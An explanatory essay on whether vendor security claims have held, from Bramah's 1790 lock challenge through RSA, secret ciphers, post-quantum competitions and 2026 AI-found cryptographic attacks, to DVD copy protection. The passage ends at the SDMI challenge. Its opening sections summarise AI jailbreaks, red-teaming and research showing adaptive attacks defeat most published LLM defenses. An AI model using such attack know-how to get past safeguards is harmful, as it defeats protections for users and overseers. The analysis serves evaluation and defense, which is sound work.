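# How vendor claims that a security problem was solved have held up

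## What a security claim says and when it has failed

A security claim is a public statement by the maker of a protective product about how well the product withstands attack. Lockmakers were publishing such claims in 1790, and makers of ciphers, copy protection and AI models have published them since. The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002) reported that in November 2001 the software company Oracle began advertising its database with the words "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 and wrote that a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing".

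Both statements are reassuring, but Oracle's is much broader. Its slogan covers every attacker and every method, with no end date, so any later break-in to an Oracle database would have proved it false. Anthropic's sentence describes one finished search, by certain people, for universal jailbreaks. It would have stayed true even if someone had found one the morning after launch, and Anthropic warned in the same announcement that preventing all of them is probably impossible.

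A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse or adding a filter. A common filter is a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, though testers differ on how wide the range must be. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior and little else. Companies search for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means having people or programs attack a system with permission. They publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

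### Five kinds of claim

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes a third kind of claim by reporting a refusal rate. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests about hacking, its new model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other vendors promise only that a break will be expensive, or only that it will come late, and these are the fourth and fifth kinds.

| Kind | What the maker claims | Example | What would refute it |
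|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute claim | Nobody can break the product | "Can't break in" (Oracle) | One break, by anyone, at any time |
| Cost claim | Breaking the product takes at least a stated amount of money, skill or effort | "Opening this safe takes $50,000 of equipment" (invented) | A break for less |
| Delay claim | The product will stay unbroken for a stated time | "Nobody will copy this game in its first 30 days" (invented) | A break before the time is up |
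| Relative claim | The product is harder to break than an earlier or rival one | Astra refuses more jailbreak requests than GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | A fair comparison in which the product does no better |
| Null-result claim | Testers looked for a break for a stated time and found none | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours (Anthropic) | Evidence that the testers did find one, or searched for less time than stated |

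Unlike most security claims, a claim that a defense will hold for a set period can be confirmed by waiting. If a game's copy protection is supposed to last 30 days, anyone can check on day 31 whether the game is on pirate sites. A claim that a defense takes a lot of time, money or computation to break can be tested only if it includes a figure. Anthropic wrote that it wants any remaining jailbreaks to be "sufficiently slow and costly" for it to catch them before wide use, but this is an aim that no jailbreak could contradict. The figure must also be large enough to matter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ciphers, which hold because breaking them would take more computation than anyone can muster, from defenses that a rack of graphics processors can break in a day.

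A relative claim can be true of a product that attackers still defeat. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with classifiers and account monitoring, so the 8.5% figure doesn't measure how often an attacker would beat the whole system, and neither does a claim that the model is "better than the last one".

People tend to overstate null results when they repeat them. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, defended the "Unbreakable" slogan by saying that ten times as many hackers had attacked the company's website since the campaign began, and "Zero times they broke in", according to IndustryWeek's *Oracle Gives 'Unbreakable' Database To Feds*. He was using a null result to support an absolute claim. In June 2026 the trade publication SecurityWeek made the same inference on Anthropic's behalf when it described the failure of outside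 testers as "underscoring the robustness of the safeguards".

How strongly a failed search for flaws supports a security claim depends on who searched. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the arithmetic for random search. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Attackers do not pick inputs at random, so a random test that finds no failures is weak evidence that an attacker won't find one.

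### Threat models, and who has to move first

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what counts as success for them. Carlini and colleagues, writing for researchers who defend machine-learning systems, argue that without one a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Suppose the makers of a program that names the object in a photograph call it "robust". An attacker with no limits can refute that immediately by swapping the photograph of a cat for one of a dog, or by tampering with the program itself. But if the makers may rule each attack unfair after the fact, no attack can refute the claim.

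Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), offer a model of a complete claim. It concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. The claim runs: 90% accuracy when the attacker knows everything about the system and may turn a picture x into any picture x′ with

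‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.031.

The left-hand side is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the attacker may shift each pixel by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The 90% is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. An attacker who lowers it to 60% within the limit has refuted the claim. If doing so takes changes of 0.1, the attacker has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defense under Carlini and colleagues' rule, because nobody claimed it would survive changes that large.

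A dispute over an AI model's security can be entirely about what counts as a successful attack. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Later that summer, Anthropic wrote that the field has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

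What the attacker knows matters as much. Cryptographers assume the attacker knows the full design and lacks only a key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. Carlini and colleagues make the same assumption in machine learning, because a maker cannot count on keeping a design secret.

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks collected before the defense was built. An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defense by someone who knows how it works or can probe it. A maker who has the list can honestly keep adjusting the product until every attack on it fails, but this shows only that those attacks fail. After release, the product stays the same while attackers study it for as long as they like. To imitate this in a test, the defense has to be fixed first, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner count an attack as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defender has finished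 specifying the defense. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker gets another turn.

Results depend heavily on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses for language models. Most had originally been reported with an attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that succeed) near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Defenses can also fail after their makers have tested them adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around 13 defenses whose inventors had tried to do so. People who have spent months making a defense work are badly placed to put the same effort into breaking it.

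### Herley's asymmetry

Attackers carry on after even the best adaptive test ends. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley worked out the consequences.

A password is safe from guessing only if no thief will ever guess it. One successful guess shows that it was unsafe, but the lack of one so far doesn't show that it is safe, because a thief may still guess it later.

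A claim that a security measure is sufficient can be refuted, but a claim that it is necessary cannot. "Twelve random characters are enough" means that every such password belongs to Y, so a single correct guess at one of them refutes it. "You need at least twelve characters" means that every password in Y has twelve or more. Refuting that would require proof that some shorter password belongs to Y, and the previous step showed that nobody can prove this of any password. Herley mentions that he has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a believer in long passwords can always answer that he has been lucky so far.

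Herley worried mainly that security advice accumulates, because new attacks can add rules but no observation can remove one. Someone who followed the usual advice and kept a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorize 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

The argument also separates vendors' claims into two kinds. "Unbreakable" is a claim of sufficiency, meaning that the product is enough to prevent the harm. A single break refutes it, but no number of years without a break can prove it. A vendor who tells customers they are unsafe without the product is making a claim of necessity, which cannot be refuted.

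Herley points out that a relative claim such as "safer with it than without it" cannot be disproved unless someone states the conditions under which the difference should appear. For example, lifeboats make no difference to a ship's passengers unless the ship sinks. OpenAI's comparison of 91.5% with 59% avoids this problem because it names a test and gives two numbers. The 
claim in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol avoids it only to the extent that outsiders can see and repeat the tests behind it.

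### Whether a narrower claim escapes

Engineers reply to Herley that people can check a security claim if it specifies the attacker and the limits. He accepts much of this. An inspector can observe whether a system meets a written list of security goals, but meeting the list doesn't show that it covers everything that could go wrong. If an attacker does something that nobody put on the list, the list was incomplete.

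Mathematical proof is the hardest case for Herley, since a proof covers every attacker that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 its team proved that it keeps one program's secrets from another. Four years later, Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do its work, violated that guarantee because the proof had not covered timing. According to Böhme, a proof guarantees specific properties in a specific model of the system, if specific assumptions hold. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, insist that how well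 the model fits the machine has to be checked by observation, since a proof cannot establish it.

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) argue in *Practicing a Science of Security* that refutation is an outdated and simplistic standard for evidence. They would rather ask how well the observations were designed and what conclusion they support. They have a point about null results. A thousand hours of testing without a break can't prove that a system will be secure next week, but it is some evidence of security, and it is stronger evidence if the testers were skilled, well paid and well informed. Herley's logic still holds, because it concerns what an observation can overturn and leaves open how much to trust a claim that hasn't been overturned.

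Engineers can make a security claim checkable by narrowing it with a threat model or a list of assumptions, but the customer usually wanted the broader claim. Someone with secrets to protect, for example, cares whether they leak by any route, not just through timing.

### The scoring rule

In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley advises describing in advance the evidence that would show you to be wrong. The last column of the table above lists that evidence for each kind of claim, and three verdicts follow from it.

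- A claim **held** if nobody is publicly known to have produced the refuting evidence by the end of the stated period or, where the maker stated none, by December 2026.
- It **held only as narrowly worded** if the words survived although someone defeated the product in a way that an ordinary buyer would call a break, for instance by a method outside the threat model or after the testers had stopped.
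- It **failed** if the refuting evidence turned up.

The verdict on a claim depends on the maker's own words at the time. After researchers found holes in Oracle's products, its security chief, Mary Ann Davidson, said that "Unbreakable" referred to fourteen independent security evaluations that the database had passed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied, in The Register, that the word "has a meaning in English". By this rule he is right, because Davidson's explanation came after the claim. Makers are also not held to what others read into their claims, so Anthropic is judged on the search it described and not on the robustness that a reporter inferred from it.

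Failed security claims are easier to find than successful ones, because breaks make news and people rarely report that a product remains unbroken. The public knows about Herley's fifteen quiet years only because he mentioned them. Any collection of remembered claims will therefore overstate how often claims fail. There is a smaller error in the other direction, because thieves and spies who defeat a product have good reason to hide it, and some claims that appear to have held will have failed in private.

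## Locks and ciphers, 1790 to 2026

The London engineer Joseph Bramah patented a lock in 1784 and argued in a pamphlet that nobody could make an instrument, other than the key, to open a lock built on the same principle. From 1790 his shop in Piccadilly displayed a padlock of this design beside a board offering 200 guineas (£210) to "the artist who can make an instrument that will pick or open this lock". This absolute claim was unusually honest because Bramah had stated publicly what would disprove it and offered to pay anyone who did so.

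The key was a small tube with slots of different depths cut into its end. When inserted, it pushed 18 iron sliders down against a spring, each to its own depth, and the barrel turned only when the notches on all 18 lined up.

Nobody won Bramah's prize for 61 years. Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London in 1851 to show his employer's locks at the Great Exhibition. In July he opened a "detector" lock by Chubb, Bramah's chief rival, in 25 minutes, and then took up the Piccadilly offer. Bramah's successors gave him a room, thirty days and a panel of three arbitrators. Hobbs fixed an apparatus to the woodwork around the lock to keep a steady turning force on the barrel. This made the sliders catch, so he could find the right depth for each. He opened the lock after about 51 hours of work, spread over 16 days.

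The firm objected that no burglar would ever get such conditions. The arbitrators ruled that Hobbs had opened the lock fairly, and the firm paid. The objection was a sensible point about the threat model, but the challenge on the board in the window had no limit on time or tools, so Bramah's claim failed. The firm could truthfully have claimed that an expert with special equipment needed two days to open the lock, which would have satisfied most people with a strongbox. The makers also improved the product. The challenge lock, now in London's Science Museum, has 13 steel sliders with a spring each, in place of the original 18 iron ones that shared a single spring.

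Hobbs's employers offered a prize for opening their own lock, and an English locksmith named Garbutt gave up after thirty days. A few years later Linus Yale junior, another American, picked a lock of the same design. Garbutt was only one man, so buyers could infer little from his failure about what Yale could do.

Some people complained that Hobbs was teaching thieves to pick locks. The 1853 treatise on locks that he helped produce answers that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than honest people could teach them. Thirty years later, Auguste Kerckhoffs applied the same idea to military ciphers, making it a rule that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works.

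### The indecipherable cipher

Giovan Battista Bellaso published a cipher in 1553 that later writers credited to the French diplomat Blaise de Vigenère and called *le chiffre indéchiffrable*, the indecipherable cipher. The sender picks a keyword and repeats it along the length of the message. The matching keyword letter determines how far each message letter moves along the alphabet. With the keyword BED, the shifts are 1, 4 and 3, so THE becomes ULH. Codebreakers had long solved simpler ciphers by counting letters, since E is the most common letter in English. That method fails here because E can become F, I or H, depending on its position in the message.

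Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian officer, published a general solution in 1863. Because the keyword repeats, a common word such as THE will sometimes line up with the same part of it twice and become ULH both times. The codebreaker looks for repeated groups in the coded text and measures the distances between them. If the distances are 15, 24 and 39 letters, their common factor suggests a keyword of three letters. The codebreaker then splits the text into three sets, each containing every third letter. Within each set, every letter has shifted by the same amount, so counting letters works again.

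Charles Babbage, the English designer of mechanical computers, had already solved ciphers of this kind in the 1850s but did not publish his method. Writers kept repeating the claim after Kasiski's book refuted it. Lewis Carroll recommended the cipher as unbreakable in a children's magazine in 1868, and a supplement to Scientific American still called it "impossible of translation" in 1917, 54 years after the book appeared.

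One relative of the Vigenère cipher, the one-time pad, really is unbreakable. Its key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused, so there is no repetition to find. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in a 1949 paper that the coded text then gives an attacker no information about the message beyond its length. The proof assumes that users follow these rules, but Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of their messages.

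Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, set out six requirements for a military cipher in 1883. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. This principle is why cryptographers assume that an attacker lacks only the key. Too many clerks and soldiers handle a system for it to stay hidden, and replacing the system takes years. The principle does not settle whether an army should publish its ciphers, and for most of the next century governments did not publish theirs.

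### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American introduced a new kind of cipher by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, known from their initials as RSA. Its users publish one key for encrypting and keep another for decrypting. The owner chooses two large prime numbers p and q and publishes their product n, along with an exponent e. To encrypt a message m, written as a number, the sender computes

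c = mᵉ mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The owner undoes this with a second exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who can split n into p and q can calculate d as easily as the owner did.

Gardner's column contained an encrypted message, a 129-digit n (RSA-129) and an offer of $100 for the solution. Gardner also reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers of the day.

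Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors of RSA-129 in April 1994. About 600 volunteers had contributed computing time over the internet for about eight months, using some 1,600 machines. The decrypted message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage" (an ossifrage is a bone-eating vulture).

The estimate had assumed that factoring methods would stand still and that the attacker would have one computer. The assumption about methods did far more damage, and it was already out of date a year later. In their full paper of 1978, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used a newer method by Richard Schroeppel, which needs roughly

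exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))

steps. For 125 digits that comes to about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 11,000 years at a million steps a second. For RSA-129 it comes to about 19,000 years. The 1994 team put its own effort at about 5,000 years for a machine doing a million instructions a second. A step and an instruction are different units, so the match is loose, but the 1978 formula was wrong by a small factor where the magazine's figure was wrong by a factor of trillions. Splitting the work among 1,600 machines, each much faster than a computer of 1977, then turned thousands of years into months.

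The estimate of 40 quadrillion years was proved wrong after 17 years. RSA survived because its users can lengthen n, the number an attacker tries to factor. The inventors recommended 200 digits in their 1978 paper, and a German team factored a number of that length in 2005. In February 2020 another team factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A common size now is 617 digits, or 2,048 bits. Compared with 250 digits, this requires about fifteen times as much computing for the owner to decrypt a message, while the usual formula for the best published factoring method puts the increase for an attacker at more than a hundred billion times. That difference gives designers a large margin for error about future attacks, as long as nobody finds a much faster method.

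### Ciphers that vendors kept secret

Several industries, including DVD makers, ignored Kerckhoffs and sold equipment with unpublished ciphers. The most widely used of these ciphers included three that protected mobile phone calls, travel cards and police radios.

| Cipher | What its makers claimed | Years in use before a public break | Cost of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1, for GSM mobile phones | A 64-bit key; in 2009, that interception was "practically unlikely" | About 9 (1991 to 2000) | In 2000, a PC with large disks, after long preparation; by 2010, a laptop, 2 terabytes of tables and phones at about $15 each |
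| Crypto-1, in the Mifare Classic card | Advanced security, with a 48-bit key | About 14 (1994 to 2008) | Under a second on an ordinary PC |
| TEA1, for TETRA radio | An 80-bit key | About 28 (1995 to 2023) | About a minute on consumer hardware |

The design of the phone cipher A5/1 leaked in outline in 1994, and Marc Briceno recovered the rest from a phone in 1999. He also found that phone networks set ten of the 64 key bits to zero, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of about a thousand. Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner published a practical attack on the cipher in 2000. When the German researcher Karsten Nohl released tables for reading calls in December 2009, a spokeswoman for the GSM Association told the New York Times that interception was "theoretically possible but practically unlikely" and that no one else had broken the code since its adoption. The second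 claim was false, because the attack published in 2000 had already broken it. A year after her statement, Nohl and Sylvain Munaut showed that interception was practical by decrypting traffic from a live network in front of an audience.

Philips, whose chip business became NXP, sold the Mifare Classic for tickets and door passes, including London's Oyster card. Nohl, Henryk Plötz and colleagues worked out much of its cipher by photographing the chip's layers under a microscope. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen showed how to recover a card's key from one or two exchanges with a reader. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop them from publishing, but the judge refused, ruling that any damage would come from the faults in the chip.

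TETRA is a radio standard for police forces, ambulances, railways and power companies. The European standards body ETSI gave it four ciphers and showed them only to manufacturers who signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and reported that TEA1, the version for commercial users and exports, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An attacker therefore has about 4.3 billion keys to try, 280 trillion times fewer than with a full 80-bit key. ETSI answered that export rules had governed the strength of the encryption and that it knew of no attacks on working networks. Customers who had seen only "80 bits" couldn't have discovered the difference. In autumn 2023 ETSI decided to publish the ciphers. It had also advised adding end-to-end encryption for sensitive traffic, but in 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one such product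 cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

All three claims failed, but secrecy alone does not make a cipher weak. Midnight Blue found no comparable flaw in TEA2, which European police forces use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept its Skipjack cipher secret for years and declassified it in 1998. Outsiders soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but they have not broken the full cipher. For A5/1, Crypto-1 and TEA1, secrecy delayed the discovery of weaknesses until millions of devices depended on them. It also makes success hard to interpret, because few people could examine TEA1 during most of the 28 years in which no flaw was publicly reported.

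### How AES was chosen

The US government's previous standard cipher, DES, was public, but the NSA had influenced its design in private and its key had only 56 bits. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was running an open competition for a successor. Each team had to publish its full design, explain its choices and give up royalties if it won. NIST accepted 15 entries in 1998 and invited everyone to attack them. The keenest attackers were the rival teams, who were skilled, knew the designs in detail and gained from every break. The competition therefore did not rely on inventors to break their own designs, which Tramèr and colleagues found inventors do badly. Within months, attackers had found weaknesses in several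 entries. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

AES has held up for 25 years. The best-known published attack on the full 128-bit version, from 2011, takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key. Cryptographers consider this a theoretical flaw, and it is of no practical use to an attacker.

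A public competition exposes bad ciphers but does not guarantee that the winner is safe. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) cites an estimate, based on the 15 AES entries, that a new cipher has about a one in three chance of being publicly broken within twelve months. He set out to measure how well competitions choose among the entries that survive.

### The 69 post-quantum candidates

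A large quantum computer could break RSA by factoring numbers quickly. It could also break elliptic-curve cryptography, which does similar jobs with shorter keys. In 2017 NIST posted 69 complete proposals for "post-quantum" replacements, which run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist quantum ones. Each proposal was a claim about how much computation an attack would need, since NIST required that breaking it take at least as much as finding a 128-bit AES key.

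Bernstein counted a proposal as broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version fell below that floor. He gave each proposal the benefit of every doubt and warns that the true failure rates could be much higher. He compared three groups.

| Group | Proposals | Broken by December 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round proposals | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken when round 1 ended | 48 | 12 | 25% |
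| Those that NIST chose for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Many of the breaks were total. Attackers forged WalnutDSA signatures in under a second and recovered the secret from Edon-K in less than a minute. By contrast, EMBLEM fell short of the minimum security level by a factor of 2⁷, and the attack was impractical. Both kinds of failure refute the claim, but they are very different for a buyer.

The last row is surprising because the proposals NIST picked failed more often than the survivors as a whole, even though its experts knew which proposals had already been broken. Only two of the 20 survivors that NIST passed over were later broken. This doesn't prove that NIST chose badly, because cryptanalysts had more reason to attack proposals that might become standards, and some of the 18 apparently sound rejects may have had less attention. Bernstein was himself involved in the contest, as a co-designer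 of several proposals and an opponent of NIST in court over its records, but his lists are public and anyone can repeat the count.

SIKE was among the ten. It relied on how hard it is to find a path between certain elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying idea in 2011, and researchers had studied it publicly for more than a decade when NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that, according to Bernstein, broke the smallest version in about ten minutes on one processor core. A follow-up attack broke a much larger version in 11 seconds. The original attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, which specialists in SIKE had not connected to the cipher.

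Longer keys could not protect SIKE as they had protected RSA, because the new attack was fast at every practical key size. The break did little harm because nobody relied on SIKE alone. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE in web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

### What AI models found in 2026

Attacks found by AI models became public on 28 July 2026, when Anthropic released *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the HAWK work took about 60 hours. The model had also sped up an attack on a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. Neither result affected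 a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders can check the HAWK attack by running it on a weaker version of the scheme, where it recovers keys in a few hours. Verifying the AES speed-up takes much more expert effort.

On 30 November Anthropic published a second set of results, about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's finished post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. The standards descend from Kyber and Dilithium, which were among the 28 proposals NIST picked in 2019 and which Bernstein still counted as unbroken. Anthropic's new method would run on a quantum computer and exploits the extra structure that makes these two schemes efficient.

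CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains why the quantum attack does not break the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The attack becomes efficient as one size parameter grows, but both standards hold that parameter at 256 and gain strength in another way. At their actual sizes, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the attacks already known. Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers, and other results in the same set strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. CIRG expects the quantum attack to improve. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

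A more serious discovery remained secret. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Otto reported that the NSA and two other US government offices said the same day that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal".

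After several days of rumor, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can repair them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no affected scheme and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This schedule is better evidence than the statement's wording of how seriously they take the problem.

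Outsiders suspect a weakness in elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, especially P-256, which is common on the web. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred this from the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred a larger curve, P-384, and long RSA keys. The list would therefore look much the same without a new attack. Two items in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) are stronger evidence. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 "was broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean a weakness that is impractical to exploit. Google also plans that, from 15 March 2027, its Chrome browser will no longer trust P-256 keys at the authorities that vouch for websites.

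| Scheme | Publicly known position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| HAWK | Affected: Claude significantly weakened it. It was only a candidate |
| AES | Claude improved an attack on seven rounds. No published result threatens the full cipher |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | The lattice attack applies in theory but costs more than older attacks. The companies say the secret weaknesses do not affect them |
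| P-256 and other 256-bit elliptic curves | Suspected. Neither the companies nor the NSA have confirmed it |
| P-384 | No known weakness. Valsorda thinks it may serve for now |
| RSA | Reportedly unaffected, but unconfirmed |

Reports conflict on whether the discovery affects RSA. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the view that it does not, while Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. Prince's advice makes sense either way, since a large quantum computer would break both.

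The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor the companies had yet confirmed this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. It also reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China might steal the work.

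Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, because defenders need time. But she doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories, so she argues that a pause would hold back defenders while adversaries carried on. She discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement the next day.

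Her argument does not settle how soon everyone should trust the replacements. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Bernstein's 36% is a reason to share his unease. CIRG recommends moving to them anyway, but combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, as Google and Cloudflare did with SIKE. The group also asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' models spent hours or months attacking ML-KEM.

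## Copy protection for films, music, games and consoles, 1996 to 2026

Encryption is usually used between people who both want to keep a message secret, but film studios and game publishers can't count on their customers to want that. Someone who buys a disc must be able to play it at home, so the player has to contain everything needed to unscramble the film, including the key. The buyer owns the player and can take it apart, watch its software run or record its output. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, which says a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key, doesn't help when the attacker also has the key.

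The attacker also needs to succeed only once. Someone who unscrambles a film can put the result online, where others can download it without knowing how to break the protection. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers argued that copy protection could not stop file sharing because a few unprotected copies would supply everyone.

Makers have mostly responded by hiding the key better and arranging to replace it after a leak. They have also relied on laws such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which bans bypassing copy protection and distributing tools that do it.

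### The 40-bit keys on DVDs

Hollywood studios would not release films on DVD until they had a way to stop people copying the discs at home. In 1996, the industry adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) to prevent this. Its designers showed it only to manufacturers who signed a license, so no outside cryptographer tested it before release.

CSS used several layers of 40-bit keys. A title key scrambled the film, and a disc key scrambled the title key. Each disc carried about 400 copies of the disc key, each scrambled with a different player key. A licensed player used its own key to unlock one of those copies, then used the disc key to unlock the title key and the title key to unlock the film. If a player key leaked, the licensing body could leave the matching copy off future discs.

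In October 1999, about three years after the first DVD players went on sale, a 15-year-old Norwegian named Jon Lech Johansen and two people he knew only online released DeCSS, a program that saved an unscrambled film to a computer's hard disk. They had a player key that Xing had failed to hide in its software player.

Hiding the player keys better would not have protected CSS for long. Its 40-bit keys had only about 1.1 trillion possible values. The machine that found a DES key in 1998 tried roughly 90 billion keys a second, and at that speed, trying every CSS key would take 12 seconds. Within weeks of the DeCSS release, the programmer Frank Stevenson showed that a design flaw let an ordinary PC find the disc key in about 20 seconds, without any player key, by trying only some 34 million possibilities. Withdrawing Xing's key from future discs therefore could not protect them.

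Eight studios sued the hacker magazine 2600 for posting DeCSS on its website. The DMCA covers only measures that "effectively" control access, and the defendants argued that a 40-bit cipher did not qualify. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this argument in August 2000, ruling that a measure is legally effective if it controls access in ordinary use, however easily an expert can defeat it. A vendor can therefore correctly call a broken product "effective" in court. Courts could not remove DeCSS from the internet, but American DVD sales kept growing until the mid-2000s, so the break did not ruin the business that CSS was meant to protect.

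### The music industry's public challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of about 200 music and technology companies, wanted to mark recordings with a watermark, a faint signal that listeners cannot hear but a music player can detect. Players that followed the SDMI rules would not play a marked song if it seemed to be an illegal copy. To test the technology, SDMI published an open letter in September 2000 inviting hackers to attack four watermarks and two related technologies, with a prize of up to $10,000.

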